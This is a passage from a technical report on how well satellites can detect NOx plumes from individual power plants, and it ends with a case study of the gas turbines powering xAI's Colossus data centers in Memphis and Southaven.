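The higher of Beirle and colleagues' two limits is nearly four times the lower, partly because NO2 near the ground is easier to measure over bright surfaces and partly because deserts have fewer clouds. Forest and green farmland are usually darker than the study's 8% threshold, so the higher limit applies to most of the eastern United States.

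A bright desert site can still lack good data. Beirle and colleagues found gaps in their map along desert coasts, including parts of the Persian Gulf. The brightness map used to identify cloud was too coarse to capture the change from sand to water, so the software classified clear coastal pixels as cloudy. The team expected a later version of the TROPOMI software, with a finer brightness map, to reduce these errors.

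The advection method compares each pixel with its neighbours, so one cloudy pixel also makes the pixels around it unusable. Beirle and colleagues left out any place with usable data less than 10% of the time.

Winter makes the shortage of data worse. European plants get on average 12% of their usable overpasses in winter, so a plant with 38 a year would have only four or five in that season. The random error of a winter average would be nearly three times that of the annual average. A captive plant that starts up in November might emit for months before TROPOMI collects enough data to detect it, while the same plant might be obvious within weeks if it started in May.

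### Plants that should have been detectable

Beirle and colleagues' catalogue leaves out 38 American power plants that emit more than 396 kg an hour, although their software picked out 36 of them as local peaks in the averaged map. It classified 26 of these peaks as point sources, but all 26 failed at least one of the final tests. The tests required estimated emissions above the detection limit, a statistical error below 30%, a correction for hills that contributed less than half of the estimate, and significant emissions in at least six separate months. The software classified the other ten peaks as broad areas of pollution, places with too much missing data, or possible artefacts.

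The catalogue underestimates emissions from American plants by 22% on average, which may explain some of these rejections. At that average bias, a plant would have to emit about 510 kg an hour for its estimate to reach 396 kg an hour.

The tests are strict because Beirle and colleagues searched the whole world without assuming where the sources were. The contiguous United States covers about 400,000 TROPOMI pixels. If a researcher flagged every pixel at least three standard deviations above its surroundings, random error would produce over 500 false alarms. At a single known location, the same threshold would give a false alarm about once in 740 tries. A captive plant's location is usually known from its permit, local news or photographs, so a researcher can accept weaker evidence there. Beirle and colleagues note that their method could estimate emissions at any known plant, including those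 the catalogue leaves out.

Even when a plant's location is known, its plume can be invisible on a particular day. Kuhlmann and colleagues show a TROPOMI image of Miami Fort, a coal plant in Ohio, on a day when it was emitting 2.3 kilotonnes a year, or about 260 kg an hour, and the wind was 5 metres per second. By the calculation at the start of this section, a plume one pixel wide would have added 2.5 × 10¹⁵ molecules of NO2 per square centimetre, four times the random error. Yet the image shows no discernible plume. The software still fitted a curve to the data, but Kuhlmann and colleagues rejected the result because the curve was too wide and too far off centre.

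They attribute the missing plume to low emissions and a fairly strong wind. Uneven pollution from several other sources near the plant probably made the plume harder to distinguish. The emission rate was below Beirle and colleagues' limit for ordinary ground, so the miss is consistent with that limit, but it shows that a calculation based only on instrument noise gives too low a detection limit for a place like Ohio.

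### Ships as a test of weak sources

Ships offer another check, because a large ship is a single source of NOx that often travels through fairly clean air. *Anomalous NO2 emitting ship detection with TROPOMI satellite data and machine learning* (2023) credits an earlier study with first detecting plumes from individual ships in TROPOMI data. That study focused on the biggest ships in its area and used a threshold for each location to separate plumes from the background, but ship plumes were still hard to distinguish from other nearby patches of NO2.

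*Supervised segmentation of NO2 plumes from individual ships using TROPOMI satellite data* (2022) used machine learning instead. The researchers combined TROPOMI images with wind data and the positions that ships broadcast by radio, which showed where each plume should be. They chose the sea between Crete and the coasts of Libya and Egypt for its busy shipping lane, many sunny days and low background NO2. To reduce the number of images without a visible plume, they considered only ships moving faster than 14 knots. If two ships were very close together, the researchers kept only the faster one.

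International rules allow the large, slow engines of many ships built since 2000 to emit 14–17 g of NOx per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, an engine producing 20 MW would emit roughly 300 kg an hour, about the same as 9,000 MW of gas turbines with SCR.

The ship's motion spreads this NOx along a longer line. At 14 knots (7.2 metres per second) across a wind of 5 metres per second, the ship moves through the air at 8.8 metres per second. Each metre of its plume then contains as much NOx as the plume of a stationary plant emitting about 170 kg an hour in the same wind. If the estimate is about right, TROPOMI can show a source of that strength in a single image over clean sea, although Miami Fort's 260 kg an hour did not show over land.

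The ship studies started with favourable cases, so they don't show that every source emitting 170 kg an hour is detectable, even at sea. But because the open sea is also dark, they suggest that the background can matter more than the darkness of the surface.

### Imagers with finer pixels

Near the stack, a plume may be only a few hundred metres wide, and an imager with fine pixels can measure it without mixing in the cleaner air around it. If the plume from a 100 kg/h plant is 300 m wide and a third of its NOx has become NO2, it contains about 8 × 10¹⁵ molecules of NO2 per square centimetre, eight times the amount in the TROPOMI example. But existing fine-pixel imagers measure NO2 much less precisely because they were designed to observe land.

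Landsat 8 and 9 and the Sentinel-2 satellites record only a few broad bands of colour, so Varon and colleagues compared a site's blue or violet-blue brightness with its brightness in an image from another day. NO2 darkens those bands slightly, and the second image helps remove the pattern of roads, buildings and soil.

The detection limit over bright, even ground is estimated to be about 500 kg an hour, which a plant emitting 0.93 g/kWh would reach at an output of about 540 MW. The evidence comes mainly from Riyadh 9, where the lowest estimated emission rate was 370 kg an hour. The plant usually emitted far more, averaging about 3,500 kg an hour across the detected plumes, yet a plume could be clearly detected in only 76% of the Landsat 8 passes considered. A missing plume generally doesn't mean low emissions, because the limit changes from one pass to the next with the quality of the comparison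 image.

Results were worse over darker and more varied ground. The Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming had 11 suitable Landsat 8 passes in 2020, and Varon and colleagues found an NO2 plume in one of them. The stack monitors recorded emissions of 800 kg an hour then, and the wind near the ground was only 1.6 metres per second. The satellite estimate was lower, at 600 kg an hour, perhaps because much of the NO had not yet become NO2.

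Clouds of condensed water from a stack also spoil the measurement. Varon and colleagues therefore suggest that gas-fired plants in warm, dry regions are the most promising targets. A large captive plant without SCR in the desert might be a good candidate, but a similar plant in Tennessee or Virginia would be much harder to detect.

EnMAP, a German satellite, and EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, record hundreds of narrow bands, which gives them more information about NO2 than Landsat has but less than TROPOMI. *High-resolution observations of NO2 and CO2 emission plumes from EnMAP satellite measurements* (Borger, Beirle and colleagues, 2025) reports the first detection of NO2 and CO2 together in power plant plumes with this kind of imager. Air Quality News' *Breakthrough in monitoring power plant CO₂ and NO₂ emissions* gives the locations as Saudi Arabia and the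 South African Highveld. Both have very strong sources, so the results are little help in judging whether weak ones can be detected.

Work with EMIT has also favoured easy conditions. In *Assessing High-Resolution NO2 Retrievals from EMIT over the Middle East* (2026), Borger, Beirle and Wagner chose the region for its bright ground and strong emissions. Gauld, Varon, Thorpe and Green published a method for measuring individual NOx sources with EMIT in 2026, and Gauld and colleagues used the method's flux calculation in their TEMPO study of Southaven.

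| Imager | Pixel size | Coverage | Evidence on weaker plumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 30 m | Every 8 days | 370 kg/h at Riyadh 9, 800 kg/h once at Jim Bridger |
| Sentinel-2 | 10–60 m | Every 5 days | 1,160 kg/h at Riyadh 8, in a city |
| EnMAP | 30 m | Selected sites | Detections only at strong sources |
| EMIT | About 60 m | Irregular, no high latitudes | Detections, but no general limit |

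The Riyadh figures are satellite estimates, while the Jim Bridger figure comes from the plant's stack monitors. Landsat and Sentinel-2 pass over in mid-morning, and cloud further reduces the number of useful images. Averaging is also harder than with TROPOMI, because a narrow plume moves across many small pixels between images. These imagers are better for confirming which stack is emitting than for following a plant from week to week.

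Automated searches could find more plumes in existing images. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage search of EMIT data. First, software calculates how closely each pixel matches the absorption of a chosen gas, and a neural network outlines patches shaped like plumes. Then the software compares light from 40 points inside each patch with light from similar ground outside it, and keeps the patch only if the difference matches the gas's known spectrum.

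Růžička and colleagues trained the network on methane plumes but could use it for NO2 because plumes of different gases have similar shapes. It found NO2 from a power plant in Iran, among other sources. NO2 was harder to detect than methane because its absorption is less distinctive in EMIT's measurements, and the system needed human checks. They did not estimate emission rates for the NO2 plumes, so their search doesn't establish a detection limit.

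Human reviewers seem to miss plumes too. Růžička and colleagues found 157 methane plumes in two years of EMIT data that earlier reviewers had left out. They conclude that the reviewers may have missed at least 25% of large plumes, partly because people look more closely at places where they expect to find one. Reviewers could miss a new captive plant for the same reason.

### New and planned satellites

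Japan's GOSAT-GW, launched in June 2025, measures NO2, CO2 and methane. It has a wide mode with 10 km pixels and a focused mode with 1–3 km pixels, which covers a strip 90 km wide (Borsdorff, Krol and colleagues, 2026, *TANGO CO2 and NO2 observations*). The European CO2M mission, planned for late 2027, will map CO2 and NO2 worldwide with pixels about 2 km on each side. Pixels this small would dilute a narrow plume less than TROPOMI's do.

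TANGO, a pair of small European satellites due for launch in 2028, will take images with 300 m pixels. One satellite will measure NO2 and the other CO2 and methane, less than a minute apart. Each image will cover a strip only 30 km wide, so operators will have to point the satellites at chosen sites. The operators expect to observe more than 10,000 sources a year.

Borsdorff and colleagues give the required random error for NO2 as 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ moles per square metre, or 2.3 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre. In a plume 300 m wide with a third of its NOx converted to NO2, that is equivalent to 28 kg an hour, about what 850 MW of turbines with SCR would emit. A plume covers many pixels, so TANGO might detect a gigawatt-scale plant with SCR in a single image if the ground and the background were very even. No one can test this before launch, and results from Landsat and TROPOMI suggest that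 plants will be harder to detect in real scenes than the noise figure implies.

TANGO's CO2 measurements may be more useful for plants that emit little NOx, because SCR doesn't reduce CO2. The mission is meant to detect sources above 2.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year in a single pass. About 550 MW of simple-cycle gas turbines or 830 MW of combined-cycle plant would emit that much if they ran all year.

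Borsdorff and colleagues plan to use the NO2 image to find the edges of the CO2 plume, because the CO2 image is much noisier. They tested this on simulated coal plants. The weakest plant emitted 2 million tonnes of CO2 a year and, by their ratio of NOx to CO2, about 570 kg of NOx an hour. Their estimates of its CO2 emissions had a random error of 18.5% and an average bias of 15.3%. A simple-cycle gas plant with SCR and the same CO2 emissions would emit only about 14 kg of NOx an hour. Its NO2 plume might be too faint to outline, and the CO2 estimate would then be less accurate than in these tests.

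## Can one plant be told apart from a city or another plant nearby?

In multi-year TROPOMI maps, software has separated strong power plants from a city about 25 km away and from other plants about 20 km away. Closer sources tend to merge into one, so the software can miss a plant near a city even if it emits more than ten times as much NOx as one that would be detectable in open desert. Imagers with finer resolution can separate plants less than 3 km apart, but only if both emit a great deal.

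### What makes up the background

Vehicles, power plants and other fuel users on the ground produced 64% of US NOx emissions in 2017, according to the estimates used in *Background nitrogen dioxide (NO2) over the United States and its implications* (Dang, Jacob and colleagues, 2023). Soils produced 17%, lightning 13%, aircraft 4% and open fires 3%.

Lightning and aircraft release much of their NOx several kilometres up, where it lasts longer and spreads more evenly. Dang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution geostationary satellite observations of free tropospheric NO2 over North America*, measured NO2 at these heights by comparing the amounts above clouds of different heights. They found an average of 13 parts per trillion in winter and 24 in spring and summer, which adds up to only 1–2 × 10¹⁴ molecules per square centimetre over the layer they studied. Satellites can be about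 five times as sensitive to NO2 high up as near the ground, so even this small amount has a large effect on the measured light, but the effect is nearly the same over a plume as beside it.

| Setting | Typical NO2 column (10¹⁵ molecules/cm²) |
|---|---|
| Remote land | 0.2–1.0 |
| American farmland | Roughly 1–2 |
| Central Europe and China in winter, outside city and industrial plumes | Up to 2.7–5.4 |
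| Mid-sized city (Boise, Omaha, Nashville) | 2.3–3.5 |
| Megacity (New York, Los Angeles) | 11–14 |

The range for remote land comes from *Detecting nitrogen oxide emissions in Qatar and quantifying emission factors* (Rey-Pommier, Chevallier and colleagues, 2023). The winter range comes from *Global seasonal urban, industrial, and background NO2 estimated from TROPOMI satellite observations* (Fioletov, McLinden and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how much NO2 would remain around 261 cities without the plumes from the cities and industry. The farmland range is a rough estimate based on the values for remote land and small cities.

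The city figures are peak values in maps of average NO2 for 2018 and 2019, from *TROPOMI NO2 in the United States*. The software used at the time may have underestimated NO2 columns in cities by 20–40%, in which case the true columns were a quarter to two-thirds higher.

### Why an uneven background is worse than a high one

The plant in the earlier example emits 100 kg of NOx an hour and adds about 1 × 10¹⁵ molecules of NO2 per square centimetre in a plume one pixel wide. If the surrounding air contains a uniform 10 × 10¹⁵, subtracting that amount leaves the plume intact.

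Now suppose the plant stands outside a city where the column falls steadily from 7 × 10¹⁵ at the centre to 2 × 10¹⁵ 25 km away. The background is lower than before, but it changes by 1.1 × 10¹⁵ across a single 5.5 km pixel, which is slightly more than the plume adds.

The background also changes over time. *TROPOMI NO2 in the United States* reports that on one September day, columns in some places differed from their annual average by a factor of five. The study recommends averaging at least a month of TROPOMI data to map the pattern reliably, and longer in winter. Even then, weather can make the overall level differ from the annual average.

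Fioletov and colleagues found that the urban part of the nitrogen dioxide column is 40–50% lower on Sundays than on workdays in most developed countries, while the background changes little. A captive plant that runs around the clock should emit about as much on Sundays as on workdays, so its plume should stand out more on Sundays. But only a seventh of the images are from Sundays, so the random error of their average is 2.6 times as large as that of an average over all days.

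Summer also helps separate a plant from a city. Around Houston, the urban part of the column in summer was 20% of its winter value, while the part from industrial sources was 42%. Comparing weekdays with weekends wouldn't work everywhere, because Fioletov and colleagues found no clear weekend drop in urban NO2 in China.

### Ways to remove the background

The simplest approach is to subtract the nitrogen dioxide measured upwind of the plant from the amount measured downwind. This works if the plant is the only important source between the two measurements. A motorway or a town there will make the plant's emissions look too high.

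A city upwind causes the opposite error, because its pollution decays as it travels downwind. With a wind of 5 metres per second and a NOx lifetime of 2.5 hours, the city's pollution loses 28% of its NOx over 15 km. If the city contributes 4 × 10¹⁵ molecules of NO2 per square centimetre upwind of the plant, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ of that is gone by the downwind point. Subtracting the full upwind amount would therefore cancel out the signal from the 100 kg/h plant's plume.

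In Qatar, Rey-Pommier and colleagues instead subtracted a single low value, taken from the cleanest 5% of measurements over nearby areas with little human activity. This removes the natural background, which is small there compared with polluted columns of 5–30 × 10¹⁵, but leaves all the pollution from the capital, Doha, in the map.

Kuhlmann and colleagues fit a sloping straight line under the plume, which can account for a background that is higher on one side than the other. This works less well if the background curves, as it may at the edge of a city, where NO2 falls steeply at first and then levels off. The bell curve that represents the plume may then include some of the city's NO2. A town about as wide as the plume is a bigger problem, because the fit can fail to distinguish the two.

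A constant background does not affect the advection method's estimate, but decaying city pollution again biases it. If such pollution adds 1 × 10¹⁵ molecules of NO2 per square centimetre throughout the 15 km circle around a plant and has a lifetime of 2.5 hours, its decay lowers the estimate by about 300 kg an hour, as much as a 300 MW plant emits at 1 g/kWh. Averaging over many wind directions reduces the error, because the city is upwind only some of the time.

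Hills can also hide a source or produce a signal that looks like one. Tehran was almost invisible in Beirle and colleagues' map of how nitrogen dioxide changes along the wind until they corrected for hills, which gave it the highest value in the world. The same correction created false features elsewhere, including some north of Los Angeles.

Another option is to subtract a map made before the plant started, as Gauld and colleagues did around Memphis. This removes the nitrogen dioxide from roads, airports and older factories without requiring an estimate of their emissions. It fails when something else changes between the two periods, and it can't be used for a plant older than the satellite record.

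Fioletov and colleagues model the surroundings instead of subtracting them. They take an area of 3° by 4° around a city and fit three components to the satellite data at once:

- a background that varies smoothly across the area and falls with elevation
- urban plumes, with emissions proportional to population
- plumes from industrial sources at known locations

This method can separate a plant from a city even when their plumes overlap, as long as the plumes have different shapes. The shapes are too similar when the plant is deep inside the city, so Fioletov and colleagues generally left out industrial sources in any 0.2° square (about 20 km across) with more than 600,000 people. They also had to group sources that were very close together. A busy port or airport could also cause an error, because it emits far more than expected for its resident population.

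### Riyadh

Riyadh is a good test because the surrounding desert is bright and rarely cloudy, and several large power plants stand in or around the city. Beirle and colleagues report that their automated search separated two plants, PP9 and PP10, which they place about 25 km from the centre. It also detected PP7 and PP8, less than 20 km from the centre, but merged them with the city.

The merging results from a rule in the software, which counts the map cells within 15 km of a peak that have at least 30% of the peak's value. If these cells make up more than 45% of the circle, the software classifies the peak as a broad area of pollution rather than a single source. Near the centre of Riyadh, pollution from traffic and industry fills enough of the circle to trigger this rule.

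The evidence for separation at about 25 km is weaker than it looks, because PP10 is the only example at that distance. PP9 is farther out. Varon and colleagues place it about 50 km east of the city, and their coordinates put it 63 km from PP8. If PP8 is less than 20 km from the city centre, PP9 must be more than 43 km from the centre.

PP8 is a strong source that can generate 2.1 GW from gas and diesel. Varon and colleagues compare estimates of its emissions that range from 1,160 to 2,050 kg an hour, or 11 to 19 times the published detection limit for desert. A plant emitting 0.42 g/kWh, which is typical of an ordinary low-NOx burner, would have to generate about 2,800–4,900 MW to emit as much.

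One of those estimates, 1,690 ± 710 kg an hour, came from TROPOMI data in the early study by Beirle's group, which examined Riyadh. The data therefore contain useful information about PP8, although the estimate's uncertainty is over 40%.

### Neighbouring plants

The German coal plants Niederaußem and Neurath are 9 km apart, and Beirle and colleagues list them as one source. Its estimated emissions fell from 4,320 kg an hour in 2018 to 2,520 in 2019 and 1,800 in 2020. Official records show a similar decline, so TROPOMI tracked the combined total well, but its measurements could not show which plant had cut its emissions. A map from the same research group, which Wiesmayer reproduces in *Pinpointing air pollution*, shows the pair as separate from Cologne and Düsseldorf.

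Two other German plants, Boxberg and Schwarze Pumpe, are 18 km apart. The search listed Boxberg but missed Schwarze Pumpe, even though Schwarze Pumpe's reported emissions were above 396 kg an hour. The software caused the miss, not the instrument. After the software finds a source, it deletes the positive values within 15 km to avoid counting the same source twice. It then skips any candidate whose own 15 km circle is missing more than 25% of its values.

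When two plants are 18 km apart, the deleted area covers about 28% of the second plant's circle, so the second plant fails. It would pass at about 19 km. Yet Kuhlmann and colleagues could identify both plumes in a single TROPOMI image.

Finer pixels help separate plants that are closer still. Qurayyah I and II, two Saudi gas plants of nearly 4 GW each, are less than 3 km apart. TROPOMI can't separate them, but in one Landsat 8 image, Varon and colleagues measured 1,930 kg an hour from one and 1,470 from the other. Rey-Pommier and colleagues used TROPOMI to estimate a single average emission intensity, 0.557 g/kWh, for three gas plants at Ras Laffan in Qatar. An average like this could hide a large difference between a plant with good emission controls and one without.

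Emissions from a neighbouring plant can spoil an estimate even when the plants are 25 km apart, as Hunter and Huntington are in Utah. On a day when Kuhlmann and colleagues tried to measure Hunter's emissions, the 30 km box downwind of it also contained NOx from Huntington.

| | Kilotonnes per year | kg/h |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter, reported | 11.5 | 1,310 |
| Huntington, reported | 6 | 680 |
| Both plants, reported | 17.5 | 2,000 |
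| Satellite estimate for Hunter | 36.7 ± 8.2 | 4,190 ± 940 |

The estimate was more than three times Hunter's reported emissions and twice the two plants' combined emissions. For CO2, which doesn't decay on this timescale, the estimate should have been close to the combined total. Kuhlmann and colleagues attribute the excess to the correction for decay. Huntington's NOx was much fresher than Hunter's, but the software corrected all of it as if it were old and much of it had already decayed.

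By their formulas, this can only be part of the explanation. A fresh plume needs a smaller correction for decay but a larger one for unconverted NO, so the two partly cancel. In the winds that Kuhlmann and colleagues accept, the combined correction is between about 2.2 and 3.1 for plumes no older than the air in the middle of the box. Even if the highest correction was applied to Huntington's NOx when the lowest was right, the total would be only about 2,300 kg an hour. Errors in the wind estimates over hilly ground may have contributed, or Huntington may have emitted more than its average that day.

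### False plumes and false trends

In a before-and-after comparison, any change between the two periods can look like a new plant, and the most common is a change in the weather. At moderate temperatures, NO2 tends to fall as the air gets warmer, but *TROPOMI NO2 in the United States* found more NO2 on days above 32 °C than on days between 26 and 32 °C. Comparing a cool fortnight with a heatwave could therefore show an increase even if no new plant had started running.

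Changes in traffic can also be mistaken for a power plant's emissions. Spring 2020 is a particularly poor baseline because pandemic lockdowns had reduced traffic. If it is compared with a later year, the nitrogen dioxide from returning traffic might be attributed to whatever had opened in the meantime. Fioletov and colleagues left March to June 2020 out of their typical values for this reason.

Wildfire smoke contributed 1–8% of the NO2 column over the western United States from June to September, according to Dang and colleagues, and the share has been rising since 2009. A single fire can have a much larger local effect. Beirle and colleagues found that some apparent point sources lasted only about a month, as can happen with large fires. Their six-month minimum removes these sources, but it would also exclude a captive plant in its first five months.

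Soil emissions rise in hot weather and cover wide areas, so they are more likely to shift the whole background than to resemble a plume. They are also hard to predict. Dang and colleagues halved their model's summer soil emissions for part of the Midwest because an earlier comparison with satellite data suggested they were too high.

Oil and gas fields are a more serious problem for detecting captive plants in places such as west Texas. NO2 columns over the Permian Basin and the Bakken field in North Dakota were more than five times as high as in the rural air upwind. Engines, flares and drilling rigs are spread over a large area, and the pattern changes as companies drill new wells, so a map from two years earlier may no longer describe the background.

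A nearby power plant that increases its output can look almost exactly like a new one. Varon and colleagues' emission estimates for PP9 in Riyadh were 1.9 times as high in summer as in winter, or 3.4 times as high without two unusual winter readings. They think demand for air conditioning was the likely cause. Comparing the same season in different years avoids this problem but doesn't help if the older plant has changed its output permanently. A researcher can check for such a change if that plant has a stack monitor.

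Emission inventories can also be wrong. Kuhlmann and colleagues found that one global inventory still listed emissions of 4 kilotonnes a year (about 460 kg an hour) for the Gorgas plant in Alabama in 2021, although the plant had closed in 2019. The inventory also put some plants in the wrong place. Subtracting a closed or misplaced plant's listed emissions from a satellite map might erase the signal from a real source nearby.

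Over longer periods, NO2 high in the atmosphere can hide a fall in emissions at the ground. From 2009 to 2017, American NOx emissions from fuel burned on the ground fell by more than a third, but the average column measured by OMI showed no trend. Dang and colleagues expect the correct air mass factor over the United States to rise by 14% over the following decade, because a growing share of the remaining NO2 will be high up. Software that doesn't allow for this will overestimate the columns by a growing amount. The error would grow by little more than 1% a year, so it matters for long-term trends but hardly affects comparisons between one year and the next.

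### From desert to industrial city

The table ranks settings by how much NOx a new plant must emit for an automated search of multi-year TROPOMI averages to detect it. Only the first two limits are published, and the others are inferences.

| Setting | NOx needed | Output at 0.42 g/kWh | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright desert, no large source nearby | About 110 kg/h | 260 MW | Published limit |
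| Farmland or forest, no large source nearby | About 400 kg/h | 950 MW | Published limit |
| Edge of a mid-sized city, or an oil and gas field | 400–600 kg/h | 950–1,400 MW | Inferred from typical columns |
| Within 20 km of the centre of a large city | 1,000–2,000 kg/h or more | 2,400–4,800 MW or more | Inferred from PP8 in Riyadh |
| Industrial city with another large plant within 10 km | No fixed limit | Not applicable | Inferred from Niederaußem and Neurath |

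The estimate for a mid-sized city assumes a nitrogen dioxide column of 3 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre, a fifth of which remains as unevenness after the researcher removes the background. In a plume one pixel wide, that unevenness is equivalent to about 60 kg an hour. Adding three times that to the limit for farmland gives a limit of nearly 600 kg an hour for the city. The figure of a fifth is a guess, and a city with a single large port or rail yard could be much more uneven.

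The estimate for large cities is based mainly on one plant, in a desert with excellent viewing conditions. Detecting a plant could be harder in a cloudier city with darker ground. But a researcher who knows the plant's location and has a good map of nitrogen dioxide from before it opened might detect a weaker source than these inferred limits suggest.

In the last setting, the new plant and its neighbour would appear as one source, so only a rise in their combined emissions could reveal the new plant. At Niederaußem and Neurath, the combined estimate changed by 1,800 kg an hour between 2018 and 2019 without any new plant. A smaller change could just mean the older plant was running more or less than usual.

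## What did satellites show at the Colossus plants in Memphis and Southaven?

In 2026, satellites measured a large increase in NO2 around the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power an AI data center called Colossus 2. Two research groups attribute the increase to the turbines with strong evidence, but the emission rate is much less certain. Gauld and colleagues estimate 870 kg an hour from satellite data, while the other group calculates 216 kg an hour from operating records. At Colossus 1, an earlier data center in Memphis, the satellite evidence is too weak to show how much NO2 the turbines added.

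xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, built both data centers. SpaceX acquired it in 2026, and it now operates as SpaceXAI.

### Colossus 1

It is difficult to isolate the nitrogen dioxide from one plant at Colossus 1 because the site is about 1.7 km from Allen, a gas-fired power plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), and the area also has a steel mill and an oil refinery.

xAI brought in 35 temporary turbines with a combined capacity of 421 MW, according to TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, an investigation from August 2025. Manufacturers' data suggested that they could emit 1,200–2,000 short tons of NOx a year. That is 124–207 kg an hour, or 0.30–0.49 g/kWh at full output. It is unclear how many of them ran. The mayor of Memphis said in April 2025 that 15 were in use, but environmentalists took thermal images that showed heat coming from 33.

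At TIME's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee analysed NO2 data from TEMPO and TROPOMI. They removed cloudy data and outliers, adjusted for the weather, and compared the periods before and after June 2024. Average NO2 rose by 3%. The highest hourly value from TEMPO rose by 79% near the data center and by 9% in Boxtown, a neighborhood a few miles away.

Neither result is strong evidence about the turbines' emissions. Imperfect weather adjustment could explain a change as small as 3%. The 79% figure compares the highest value in each period, which one calm morning or one noisy pixel can determine. Sun argued that peaks matter more than averages for health, which is a good reason to study them, but they are not a reliable measure of a plant's output. Fu and Sun noted that Allen was running more than before and attributed the changes to the combined influence of both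 plants. xAI did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

University of Memphis researchers reported in The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* that satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles after September 1, 2024, the date they give for the start of operations. The data did not include NO2.

A computer model calculated how the NO2 emissions that xAI had reported would spread over Boxtown and another neighborhood 11 km away. The modeled concentrations were well below national standards. An independent laboratory measured the air in Boxtown for two days in June 2025, and its NO2 readings agreed closely with the model. But two days is a short test, and the model would miss any emissions that xAI did not report.

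The two analyses therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both are compatible with a small rise in average NO2, and only the University of Tennessee team used satellite data to look for one.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues later made a more careful comparison of autumn 2024 with autumn 2023 in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026). Relative to the surrounding area, the NO2 column within 5 km of Colossus 1 rose by 0.25 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.46). This is below 0.33 × 10¹⁵, the smallest change their method could reliably detect at this site. The figure also includes any change at Allen, so they did not attribute it to the data center.

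### The increase at Southaven

The Southaven plant is about 1.5 km from Colossus 2, just across the state line. The first temporary turbines arrived in August 2025. Mississippi treated them as mobile equipment, which could operate without an air permit if each unit stayed less than a year.

The fleet then grew quickly. The company said in January 2026 that it was running 27 turbines, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, but state regulators counted 46 on the site in May, 60 in June and 69 in July. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported 59 in mid-July, based on communications between the company and regulators. By then installed capacity was nearly 1,800 MW. Fourteen turbines have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), and the others use water injection.

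Gauld and colleagues first compared maps of average NO2 for April to July 2025 and the same months of 2026. Within 10 km of the plant, the mean column rose by 50%, from 2.2 to 3.3 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre. In 2025 the highest values were over Memphis, about 10 km to the northeast. In 2026 they were in the map cell immediately north of the turbines, the direction in which the average wind was blowing.

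Using 2025 as the baseline makes the increase in the peak look larger. That spring was windier, and the peak column was only 3.2 × 10¹⁵, compared with 4.0 × 10¹⁵ in 2024. The 2026 peak of 5.3 × 10¹⁵ is 66% above the 2025 peak but only about a third above the 2024 peak.

Qiang and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each TEMPO scan from 2026 with scans from the same date and hour in both earlier years. They also subtracted the average column over places 10–20 km away with similar roads, land use and earlier NO2 levels, so weather changes that affect the whole area mostly cancel out. From April to July, NO2 within 5 km of the turbines rose by 1.10 × 10¹⁵ relative to those places (confidence interval 0.58–1.66). With 2024 alone as the baseline, the increase was 1.06, so the choice of year hardly affects the result.

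The change also appeared in TROPOMI's measurements. From 2019 to 2025, the spring excess near the site was 0.05–0.21 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre. In 2026 it was 0.79 × 10¹⁵ higher than in the previous two years.

Qiang and colleagues scored how unusual the 2026 change was at 656 urban locations across the United States, relative to each location's own history. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location exceeded 1.82. They also searched TEMPO data for the contiguous United States without specifying source locations. Southaven had the largest lasting increase in every version of the search that covered all four months. In some versions that left out part of the spring, a Colorado wildfire ranked higher.

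When Qiang and colleagues ranked places by how far their NO2 in 2026 exceeded that of their surroundings, instead of by how much that excess had grown, Southaven came ninth, behind long-standing urban and industrial centers. A researcher without a map from before the turbines arrived would have seen a strong source in Southaven, but could not have told from the 2026 map that it was new.

### Why the turbines are the likely source

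The obvious alternative source is TVA's Southaven plant, which also burns gas and is only 1.5 km from the turbines, far too close for TEMPO to separate the two. But the plant has stack monitors, and Gauld and colleagues report that its emissions averaged about 21 kg an hour over the year of the study, with a monthly peak of 25. Its emissions from April to June 2026 were 16% above the average for the previous two years, an increase of about 3 kg an hour.

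Qiang and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that a change in wind direction could have blown more of Memphis's pollution over the site. To test this, they rotated the images from all three years using one year's winds at a time. With the 2026 winds, NO2 downwind of the turbines increased by 1.51 × 10¹⁵ relative to the upwind side. With the 2024 or 2025 winds, the increase was 0.25 × 10¹⁵ or less. If the pollution had already been there, the increase would not have depended on using the 2026 winds.

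The increase also fell by half within about 4 km of the turbines and was larger in light winds, as one would expect of a nearby source. Before the turbines arrived, the excess had no relationship to wind speed. Construction is an unlikely cause, because NO2 did not rise during the months of building before the first turbines arrived. It did not rise measurably at a large data center under construction in Louisiana either.

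Each additional 100 MW of turbines without SCR was associated with an increase of about 0.16 × 10¹⁵ in the NO2 column, with a wide confidence interval of 0.05–0.26. At the Abilene campus in Texas, where the permit application listed ten turbines with SCR, Qiang and colleagues found a change of 0.19 × 10¹⁵, which was not statistically significant. Abilene also gets much of its power from the grid, which makes it a weaker test of SCR.

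Ground measurements can't confirm the Southaven result. The two nearest recently active NO2 monitors are 25 and 28 km away, and the satellites found no increase over either. The temporary turbines have no continuous stack monitors.

### From the plume to 870 kg an hour

To estimate emissions, Gauld and colleagues used wind rotation to average TEMPO's hourly images over two weeks at a time. They made a background map by averaging rotated images from December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived. For each two-week period, they scaled this map to match the NO2 upwind of the plant and subtracted it from the average. They then calculated the flow of NO2 across the plume and converted it to NOx using a NOx-to-NO2 ratio of 1.38.

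The same flux calculation underestimated emissions at seven American power plants with stack monitors, all away from cities, by a factor of 1.78 ± 0.14 on average. The factors for individual plants ranged from 1.44 to 1.89. The comparison used fortnights in which the monitors averaged less than 1,500 kg an hour. The correlation was 0.77, so the satellite estimates accounted for about 60% of the variation in the monitor readings.

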